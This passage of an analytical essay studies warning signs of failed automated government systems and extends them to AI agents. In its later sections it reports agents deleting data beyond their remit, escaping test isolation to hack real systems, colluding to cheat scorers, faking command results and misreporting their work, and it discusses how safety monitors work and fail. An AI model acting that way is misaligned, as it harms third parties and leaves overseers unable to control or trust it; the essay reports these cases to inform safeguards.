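Some entries were hard to judge. HMRC told the auditors that its staff, not software, decided each suspension, but the staff did so without the payroll records that had cleared people in the pilot, so they lacked the information that human review requires. HMRC's entry for early savings is also debatable, because it won extra funding on interim pilot results, which are at least some evidence. The Dutch model gets a "no" for penalty before review because officials examined the files it selected, even though the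 recovery rule later ruined families.

The top row is the most surprising, because two of the three failed deployers with an established entry had measured their errors. Human Services knew that averaging nearly always gave a different debt from a calculation by hand, and HMRC knew from its pilot that almost two in five of its suspensions hit eligible families, but both went ahead. An inspector who asked only whether a test existed would have passed them, so it is better to ask what result would have stopped the launch.

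Penalty before review best separates the failures from the other cases, since it is present in four of the five failures and absent from both deployments that tested first. Disclaimed accuracy is much less useful because it doesn't apply to systems the deployer built itself, and vendors disclaim accuracy for good software as well as bad.

Amsterdam also shows a limit of the whole list, because the city had none of the precursors that could be established and its model still treated groups unequally. The list covers whether a deployer will notice and contain errors, not whether the system will make them.

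### The cases were chosen because they failed

The table can't show that any of these precursors predicts failure, because it covers only deployments that went wrong and what they had in common. If most successful deployments also lack an accountable owner, a missing owner doesn't indicate higher risk. Anyone who scores the cases today also knows how they ended, and is likely to resolve doubtful entries to fit the outcome.

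Most research on the subject can suggest warning signs to look for, but it can't show how often the same signs occur in deployments that turn out well. Carnegie UK's *Automating Public Services* identifies 61 automated systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States canceled or paused. The taxonomy in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* is based on 283 failures and no successes. Salahuddin and colleagues list ten causes of governance failure but have yet to validate them with interviews and case studies.

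Incident databases don't fill the gap. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the two most prominent ones collect cases mainly from news and trade media, so they miss failures that reporters don't hear about. They also don't record how many systems are in use. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) warns that without such context, people will probably take a growing number of reports to mean that AI is becoming more hazardous, when it may only be more widely used.

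Plainfield's crime forecasts and Foodstuffs' face recognition in the years before its trial both had some of the precursors but no known disaster. But Foodstuffs kept no records from those years, so nobody can tell how many customers its staff wrongly approached.

The US government's inventory of its own AI gives a rough idea of how common missing safeguards are. Agencies must report on the safeguards that the White House budget office requires for "high-impact" systems. More than 85% of the high-impact systems in use in 2025 lacked some of the required information, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 445 high-impact systems, including some not yet in use. Agencies reported that pre-launch testing was complete for 45 and in progress for 82, and they left the answer blank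 for 318. They reported an established appeals process for 16.

A blank could mean either that the test was not completed or that it was completed but not recorded. The share of these systems with no completed test is therefore between 18%, if every blank was a completed test, and 90%, if none was. At 90%, missing tests would be so common that they would do little to distinguish systems that later caused scandals from those that succeeded.

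### How much a precursor is worth

The value of a precursor depends on how much more common it is among failures than among other deployments. Bayes' rule gives the risk after seeing a precursor, just as it gives the precision of a face recognition alert. The base rate is now R, the share of all deployments that fail badly. The hit rate becomes a, the share of failures with the precursor, and the false-positive rate becomes b, the share of other deployments with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of deployments fail badly, and that a precursor appears in 90% of the failures and 40% of the rest. Seeing it raises the risk to

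(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.4) ≈ 11%.

The precursor is present in nine of every ten failures, but about eight of every nine deployments that have it do not fail. Several precursors together can predict failure better, depending on how independent they are.

| What the regulator sees | Deployments that fit, per 1,000 | Of these, fail badly | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
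| One precursor | 425 | 45 | 11% |
| Three that always appear together | 425 | 45 | 11% |
| Three that share a cause half the time | 261 | 41 | 16% |
| Three independent ones | 97 | 36 | 37% |

In the fourth row, the three precursors are all present or all absent in half of the deployments and vary independently in the other half, which removes most of the gain from having three. The real precursors surely overlap too. Rite Aid's customers could not contest a match partly because the company kept the system secret, so those two entries in its column largely record the same fact. In Australia, the promised savings gave officials a reason to remove the compliance officer's check. If all ten precursors were present, each as strong as the one in the example and independent of the others, the risk would come to 99%, but that figure is not credible because the precursors are unlikely to be independent.

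A missing test could be a nearly useless or quite informative predictor of failure, depending on what agencies would have written in the 318 fields left blank in the federal inventory. Suppose that 5% of deployments fail and that all the failures lacked a completed test. If 90% of the other deployments also lacked one, a missing test would raise the estimated risk of failure only to 5.5%. If 18% of them lacked one, it would raise the estimated risk to 22%.

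The absence of a precursor can be more informative than its presence. In the example, a deployment without the precursor has a 0.9% risk of failure. A regulator could use the list to decide which deployments to leave alone, and look harder at the 425 that have the precursor. Their 11% risk is too low to justify a ban, but it easily justifies asking for a test on local data. A regulator that banned every deployment with a precursor would repeat the mistake this history describes, because it would be imposing penalties based on a flag that is usually wrong.

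Penalty before review depends less on these statistics, because the harm it causes can be calculated directly. If a deployer penalizes everyone it flags, the number of innocent people it penalizes is the number of flags times the share that are wrong. HMRC's pilot wrongly suspended 1,411 of 3,656 families, or 39%. At that rate, the 23,794 enquiries of the first rollout would have stopped payments to about 9,200 eligible families, even if HMRC had kept every safeguard. The actual number was about 14,000. Roughly two thirds of the harm was therefore predictable from the pilot, and the changes made after it probably account for most of the rest.

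### What other fields know about early signs

Safety researchers distinguish lagging indicators, such as injuries and deaths, from leading indicators, which are supposed to change before an accident. Common leading indicators include inspections, training and managers' attitudes. One much-studied example is safety climate, which is how much priority employees think their organization gives to safety.

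Safety climate and injuries are correlated, but it's unclear which comes first. A 2010 meta-analysis by Jeremy Beus and colleagues found that past injuries predicted an organization's safety climate better than the climate predicted later injuries. A bad accident evidently changes what employees think of their employer. A survey that measures climate and injuries at the same time can't separate the two effects. *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury* (Min, Jang and colleagues, 2024) has this limitation because it used a single round of survey data from Korean workers. The same doubt applies to the table of precursors, since much of its evidence comes from people who investigated a deployment because it had already gone wrong.

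Many studies also measure the wrong outcome. *Systematic Literature Review on Indicators Use in Safety Management Practices*, which covers utility companies, reports that in most of the papers it reviewed, good safety management predicted whether workers follow safety rules and take part in safety activities. But workers who follow the rules don't necessarily have fewer accidents. A study of AI deployments would make the same mistake if it showed that organizations with an accountable owner write better risk assessments, but not that their systems fail less often.

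Changing a precursor that predicts accidents may not prevent them. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, found no eligible studies of whether changing safety culture reduces accidents, but it found 11 studies of efforts to improve safety climate and norms, only two of them randomized trials. Appointing an owner for every AI system might therefore achieve little if a missing owner is only a symptom of an organization that doesn't care about errors.

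The nuclear industry has made the most systematic use of precursors. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the water level cut back the emergency cooling. They noticed the problem after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at low power, so it suffered no serious damage. Eighteen months later, much the same sequence of events melted about half the core at Three Mile Island, a plant by the same designer.

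The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run an Accident Sequence Precursor program since 1979. For each reported event, such as a failed pump or a loss of outside power, its analysts use a model of the plant to calculate the probability that the event would have led to core damage. An event counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

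The program has two advantages over anything that exists for flagging systems. All commercial plants must report such events, so the analysts also learn about plants that never have an accident. The analysts also have engineering models of how a failed pump could lead to a damaged core. But their precursors are events in running plants rather than features of a plan. No American commercial reactor has had a core-damage accident since 1979, so nobody can check the calculated probabilities directly against accidents.

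A similar exchange of warnings might have helped benefits agencies. Robodebt began averaging incomes in July 2015, a month before Michigan switched off the automatic fraud findings that had partly relied on the same kind of averaging. Australian officials already had their own lawyers' advice, so a report from Michigan might not have stopped them, but they would have found it harder to call the problem theoretical.

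Near misses are useful only if people recognize them. In experiments that Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published in 2008, participants judged a manager whose space mission had escaped disaster by luck about as favorably as one whose mission had succeeded without a near miss. HMRC's pilot fits this pattern. It wrongly stopped the payments of 1,411 families without a public outcry, and HMRC judged that the pilot had "over-achieved against its objectives".

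### Attempts to predict AI incidents

Forecasting is an established practice in epidemiology, aviation, shipping and cybersecurity, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the unsolved problems for AI. The paper also finds no widely adopted system for collecting near misses with AI, and the main legal definitions don't help. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires reports of serious incidents that have caused harm but not of near misses, so a deployer that catches a wrong match just before calling the police would not have to report it.

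Forecasting the number of incidents is also different from predicting which deployments will fail. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. A regulator that wants to inspect before launch needs to predict which deployments will fail.

Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, come closer to that. Their software takes a description of a new AI product and finds past incidents that might be relevant to it. It draws on 2,034 incidents and compares products with them on eight features, such as the technology, the field of use and the intended users. It then calculates

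relevance = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β_t × s + b),

where each m is 1 if the product and the incident share a feature and 0 if they don't, s measures how similar their descriptions are, the β's are weights learned from examples, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. To produce the examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 50,000 pairs of products and incidents on qualities such as coherence and contextual relevance.

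A language model rated the software's suggested incidents as more relevant than those from a simpler method in 86.2% of comparisons, and in 85.3% for products that appeared in the following 20 months. The people who checked a sample of the comparisons also judged relevance. Tang and colleagues did not check whether any of the newer products later caused harm, so these figures do not show whether the software can predict failure.

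The eight features describe the product but not the precautions its user takes. Two shops with the same face recognition software would get much the same list of incidents, even if one had a trained reviewer and the other called the police after every alert. After 21 people had tried the system, Tang and colleagues partly addressed this by adding 13 features, including existing safeguards and vulnerable groups, and the language model's preference rose to 91.4%. The tool could help a deployer write a risk list that goes beyond bad publicity, but no one has tested whether it predicts failure.

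### A study that could test the list

A proper test would score deployments on these precursors before launch, then wait to see which ones fail. Public algorithm registers make this possible for government deployments. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020, and the Netherlands followed with a national one in December 2022, according to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026). Britain made its reporting standard mandatory for central government departments in 2024.

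The US inventory is the best starting point because it includes systems at every stage. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to list pre-deployment, pilot, deployed and retired systems. AI Analytics counts 1,479 in pre-deployment and 440 in pilots, so researchers could score 1,919 systems before a full launch. The study would need five steps.

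1. Researchers list the deployments before launch and keep every one in the study, including those that an agency later renames or reclassifies.
2. Two people score the ten precursors independently, using only documents from before the launch. Their rate of agreement shows whether the definitions are clear enough.
3. The researchers define a bad failure in advance, for example as a system that penalizes at least 100 people of whom at least a third are innocent.
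4. After a year of use, investigators re-examine a random sample of flags from every deployment. A sample of 100 gives the precision to within about ten percentage points.
5. The researchers compare how often each precursor appeared among the failures and among the rest, and which precursors appeared together.

The fourth step is expensive, but relying on scandals to reveal failures would bias the result. Secrecy and missing records make a failure less likely to come to light, so deployments with those precursors could look safer than the others. Only searching every deployment equally thoroughly for errors would correct this.

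The registers could supply the list of deployments but not most of the scores. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries. Almost every register had a field for the type of technology, but only the American one had a field for appeals. Two registers had a field for risks, and two had a field for outside evaluation. The American register had the most fields, but on average agencies filled in only 55% of them. Researchers would therefore have to request contracts, letters and pilot reports from the agencies, and agencies that refuse may differ from those that agree.

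Registers also leave out some of the deployments that matter most. The EU's planned database of high-risk systems has a non-public section for policing, migration and border control. The US inventory covers only AI and excludes the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. No comparable register exists for systems used by shops.

Some US agencies don't give their AI systems permanent identification numbers, which makes the systems harder to follow from year to year. Brookings could match just over 1,000 systems between the 2024 and 2025 inventories, about half of the 2024 list. Of these, 32 had lost their designation as affecting rights or safety, including nine law enforcement systems at the Department of Justice. Researchers who studied only the systems that kept the designation would miss these 32.

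The number of failures limits which precursors the study could confirm. If 5% of 445 high-impact systems failed badly, there would be about 22 failures. That is enough to confirm a precursor that appears in 90% of failures and 40% of the other systems, but not one that appears in 60% of failures and 40% of the others. If only 1% failed badly, there would be four or five failures, too few to confirm either precursor.

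Epidemiologists who study rare diseases get around this with a case-control study, which would also be quicker here. Researchers would match every well-documented failure with several deployments of the same kind, size and year that have passed an independent check of their errors. People who don't know which deployments failed would then score the precursors from documents with the names removed. This could estimate a and b in Bayes' rule, but not R. Robodebt would be difficult to disguise, but few scorers would recognize a mid-sized city's parking or housing system.

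## Do the same precursors apply to AI agents?

Most of the systems in this history produced a list of people or places, and employees then acted on it. MiDAS came closest to an exception, since it also imposed penalties by itself. With an AI agent, someone gives it a goal, such as clearing out old files or booking a trip, and the agent works out the steps and carries them out itself.

### From flags to actions

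Somebody can check a flagging system's mistake before it hurts anyone, but an agent's mistake may have done damage by the time anyone checks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one test from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave on safety tests. An agent had to free up space in a file store that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A deployer can restore a deleted file if it kept a copy, but it can't take back an email that an agent has sent.

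Agents also take too many steps for a person to review each one. If an agent takes 50 steps in ten minutes and each step takes a minute to review carefully, the reviewer needs 50 minutes for every ten minutes of the agent's work. But if only two of the 50 steps are hard to reverse, such as a payment and a deletion, reviewing just those takes two minutes. Learned Hand's rule justifies that review. If one deletion in 1,000 is wrong and a wrong one costs $100,000, the expected loss is $100 per deletion, far more than the cost of a minute of review.

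A deployer may not be using the model it tested. Salahuddin and colleagues point out that vendors usually run AI tools on their own computers and sell access by subscription, while standards for managing suppliers assume that the buyer acquires the software. A vendor can replace the model, so an agent that passed a test in March may run on a different model in June. HMRC also launched something different from what it had tested, but its own staff had made the change and could have known about it.

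Finally, an employee can start using an agent without any purchase. Salahuddin and colleagues write that an employee can adopt a tool in minutes, while an organization needs months or years to write rules for it. A tool that frontline staff picked up themselves may also fall outside the responsibilities of the technology, security, legal and purchasing departments. The paper cites a 2025 survey by the security company UpGuard, in which more than 80% of workers used AI tools their employer had not approved, 38% had shared confidential data with AI platforms, and 52% had received no training in using AI safely. The survey covers all kinds of AI tools, most of them probably chatbots. It also doesn't show how many employers test or monitor the agents they have approved, which would be more useful to know.

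### How errors add up

If an agent gets each step right with probability r, errors are independent, and nobody corrects them, the chance that it completes n steps without an error is r^n. At 99% reliability per step, the chance for 50 steps is 0.99^50 ≈ 61%.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

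An agent can therefore complete a ten-step demonstration nine times out of ten and still usually fail at a 200-step job.

Neither assumption is quite true. Agents do correct many of their own mistakes, for example by running a program, seeing it crash and fixing it. If they repair a share c of their errors in time, the chance of success becomes

(1 − (1 − r)(1 − c))^n.

With r = 99% and c = 80%, the agent finishes 50 steps successfully about 90% of the time instead of 61%. This doesn't help with irreversible steps, because c is zero for those.

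Errors within one task also tend to cluster. In the extreme case, an agent might misunderstand 1% of its tasks and get every step of them wrong, while making no mistakes in the other 99%. Its reliability per step and its task success rate would then both be 99%. The 61% figure is therefore too low for a single agent whose errors cluster.

When many agents work together, though, clustering can turn one error into hundreds. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. An agent cheated if it passed an automated check without properly doing the task. When agents knew that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256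 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it cheated. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a different problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had seen none. A deployer that catches a bad shortcut therefore also has to remove it from whatever the other agents can read. It also can't assume that a second agent is an independent check on the first, just as a second human reviewer isn't one if they already know the first reviewer's verdict.

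### What was missing when agents went wrong

On July 18, 2026, an agent run by the AI developer Anthropic sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the agent, based on its model Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them. One page had a tip form. The agent wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the website contained no description, and submitted the form without a name.

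The Claude model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A list of forbidden actions works only if its author anticipates every harmful action. Anthropic could have blocked all form submissions except those it approved, which would have been safer for an agent visiting random pages.

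Anthropic did not notice the tip until September 28, 72 days later. The police learned of it only when the company told them in October, and they called the delay "unacceptable". According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators, so the recipient's own safeguard stopped it.

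The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and attributes most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. That explanation doesn't fit the tip well, because the agent faced no obstacle. Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all the described cases in tests, but it hasn't shown that they would catch new kinds of action. It has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring works.

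More serious incidents happened during tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding between the two companies was to blame. OpenAI had a similar incident. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) cites a source who said the companies involved had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Checking beforehand whether a test environment can load an outside web page takes a minute, but someone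 has to be responsible for doing it.

In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately left internet access on. Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tests ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so this rate is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer would see. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in these tests.

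The largest known incident took place at OpenAI in July 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated it with the research group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation, and that 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The most common reason in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

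*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a METR text reposted by beSpacific, records that three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Their agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, so the investigation can't establish which one failed. But isolation clearly did not work, and no alarm stopped the agents during the week the investigators studied. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has tried that claim. Greenblatt cites an OpenAI presentation that may bear on it, which says agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. If OpenAI knew this at the time, it had two months' warning.

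Developers' tests push agents harder than most customers do, but ordinary users have run into the same gaps. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit when it deleted his live database, although he had repeatedly told it not to change anything. The agent also told him, wrongly, that the data could not be restored. Nothing enforced his instruction, because the agent had the same access to live data as to test data. Replit's chief executive apologized and said the company would separate the two automatically, a change in permissions that works whether or not the agent follows instructions.

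West Midlands Police got into trouble with an AI assistant that took no actions. Before a football match in Birmingham in November 2025, the force supplied evidence that led to a ban on supporters of the visiting team, Maccabi Tel Aviv. Among other errors, the evidence cited trouble at an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that was never played. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told a committee of MPs that the mistake came from a Google search. In January 2026 he corrected this in a letter, saying it came from Microsoft Copilot, and he retired within days. Asking West Ham or checking a list of past fixtures would have exposed the error. The force's leaders also did not know that one of their documents relied on AI, so they could hardly have required anyone to check the AI's output.

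### How often do agents misbehave?

Gray Swan's tracker measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. The table also uses figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

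| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These rates come from test scenarios that Gray Swan wrote to measure hazards, and real work may prompt the same behavior less often. The comparison between models is more useful than the rates themselves. The rates for three Google models differ by a factor of nearly eight, so a deployer that knows only the brand knows very little about the risk, and a change of model behind the same service could affect the rate more than anything the deployer does.

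Agents also fail without cheating. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic. The remaining 59% is not a rate of harmful errors, because a bad result does little harm if the client rejects it.

Reports from users show what goes wrong in practice but not how often. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 such reports from public posts. A language model classified 622 as involving destructive actions and 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and the collection, like other incident databases, leaves out tasks that went smoothly.

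Developers have better data on actual use, but their figures need to be read as carefully as the accuracy claims for face recognition. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety documentation, reports that the company's monitoring found its Claude Mythos Preview model circumventing a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single response from the model, and one task can take many. If a task takes 50, a rate just under 0.01% per completion could mean that nearly 0.5% of tasks involve a circumvention. The monitoring may also miss some circumventions.

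### Which precursors carry over?

Most of the original precursors also make sense for agents, though several need rewording. The table below combines difficulty of contesting and secrecy into one precursor.

| Precursor | Present if | Compared with the original list |
|---|---|---|
| Savings booked early | A budget counts the savings before a trial has finished | Same |
| Reliability disclaimed | The vendor refuses to vouch for the agent's work | Same |
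| No accountable owner | No named person answers for the agent, including one that staff adopted themselves | Broader |
| No contained test | Nobody has tried the agent on the deployer's own tasks in a copy of its systems | Reworded |
| Changed since the test | The model, tools or permissions differ from those tested | Reworded |
| Irreversible action before review | The agent can delete, pay, send or publish without approval | Reworded |
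| Outsiders missing from the risk list | The listed risks cover the deployer and its data but nobody else the agent can reach | Reworded |
| Logs that nobody reads | No one samples finished tasks, or there is no error level at which to stop | Reworded |
| Untraceable agent | People affected can't tell that an agent acted or whom to contact | Reworded |
| Broad permissions | The agent can reach data, accounts or websites that its task doesn't need | New |
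| No undo | The deployer has not tried restoring what the agent could damage | New |
| No alert on unusual actions | Nothing blocks or reports an action outside the agent's normal work | New |

An inspector could check for the new precursors in the agent's access settings, backup records and monitoring rules. In some ways this is easier than judging whether a benefits agency's reviewers have enough information, because the access settings show whether the agent can delete the live database.

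Testing is the hardest safeguard to apply to agents. Amsterdam could first try its welfare model on old applications without affecting anyone. An agent has to take actions to be tested, and several of the worst incidents so far happened during tests. Using a closed copy of the deployer's systems prevents this but makes the test less realistic. The source who spoke to Axios said the evaluations had internet access to give a realistic picture of the models' abilities. A deployer with ordinary tasks has an easier choice than someone testing for hacking. It can begin with a closed copy, then let the agent propose real actions that an employee carries out, and only then give the agent the permissions it has been shown to need.

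In these incidents, broad permissions and missing alerts seem to matter most. Replit's agent could write to a live database, Anthropic's could submit forms anywhere, and the agents in the hacking tests could reach the internet. The false tip went unnoticed for ten weeks. One of the four break-ins at Anthropic's evaluation partner happened in January 2026, but nobody identified it until August. Like the original list, this one is flawed because it draws only on cases that went wrong. Useful agents generally need some access to email, files or the web, so broad permissions may be nearly as common among deployments that cause no trouble.

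As with penalties before review, a deployer doesn't need such statistics to estimate the harm from irreversible actions. If agents carry out N tasks a day with m irreversible actions each, and a share q of those actions is wrong, the deployer can expect N × m × q irreversible errors a day. With 1,000 tasks, two such actions per task and an error rate of 0.1%, that is two errors a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on the type of action, such as sending a meeting invitation or paying an invoice.

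### The monitor is a flagging system too

Anthropic has since added the kind of alert that was missing. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The software blocks these actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a human. This is a form of review before a penalty, in which the software does the first check.

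Such a monitor looks for something rare, so it has the base-rate problem of any flagging system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one action in 10,000 is harmful, and that the monitor catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. Only about 2% of its alerts would be correct. That may be fine if an alert only means that an employee glances at the action. But if every alert ends the task, the monitor will stop about 22% of harmless 50-step tasks (1 − 0.995^50). Employees who lose a fifth of their work to false alarms will probably ask someone to switch the monitor off. Salahuddin and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 66% of the teams that watch for cyberattacks could not keep up with their alerts.

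Reading logs afterwards has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for more break-ins. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. A person spending one minute on each of the 9.2 million would have needed more than 75 years of full-time work, so a company on this scale has to rely on AI for most of the review.

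### Reasons to worry less

Agents are improving quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 failed one of Anthropic's tests of reckless behavior 25.0% of the time, and the later Claude Mythos Preview failed it 0.8% of the time, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. A precursor such as irreversible action before review might matter less if agents' actions were almost always right.

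But progress in the best models doesn't protect people who use other models, as the 62.8% in Gray Swan's table shows. Results also vary with the test. When testers had already written the beginning of its response, Mythos Preview still took destructive actions in 18% to 25% of cases, about half the rate of Claude Opus 4.6. People will also give reliable agents more work. If the error rate falls from 25.0% to 0.8%, as it did, and the number of tasks grows a hundredfold, there will be about three times as many errors. Anthropic urged early users of Mythos Preview not to deploy it unmonitored.

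Agents also leave logs, which counts in their favor. Anthropic could go back to January and reconstruct what its model had done, while no one can now find out what happened after Rite Aid's unresolved alerts. METR has urged AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ordinary deployers could do the same on a smaller scale.

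Logs are less reliable if agents can alter them, though, so a deployer should store them where the agents can't write to them. At OpenAI, more than 96 transcripts, over 7% of those in the investigators' data, contained command results that agents had deliberately faked. The fakes were easy to spot, and the agents tried but failed to alter the original records.

Agents may also make fewer harmful mistakes than the employees who would otherwise do the work. People also delete databases and send messages to the wrong address, so Inzlicht's complaint about comparing AI with perfection applies here too. The rates above don't show whether agents do less harm, because Gray Swan's tracker has no human baseline and the Remote Labor Index compares the quality of finished work, not the damage done along the way. A deployer can test this by giving agents and employees the same sample of its own tasks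 and counting each group's harmful errors. It should also count how many cases each error affects, because many copies of an agent can quickly act on the same mistake, while an employee with a mistaken idea usually spoils one file at a time.
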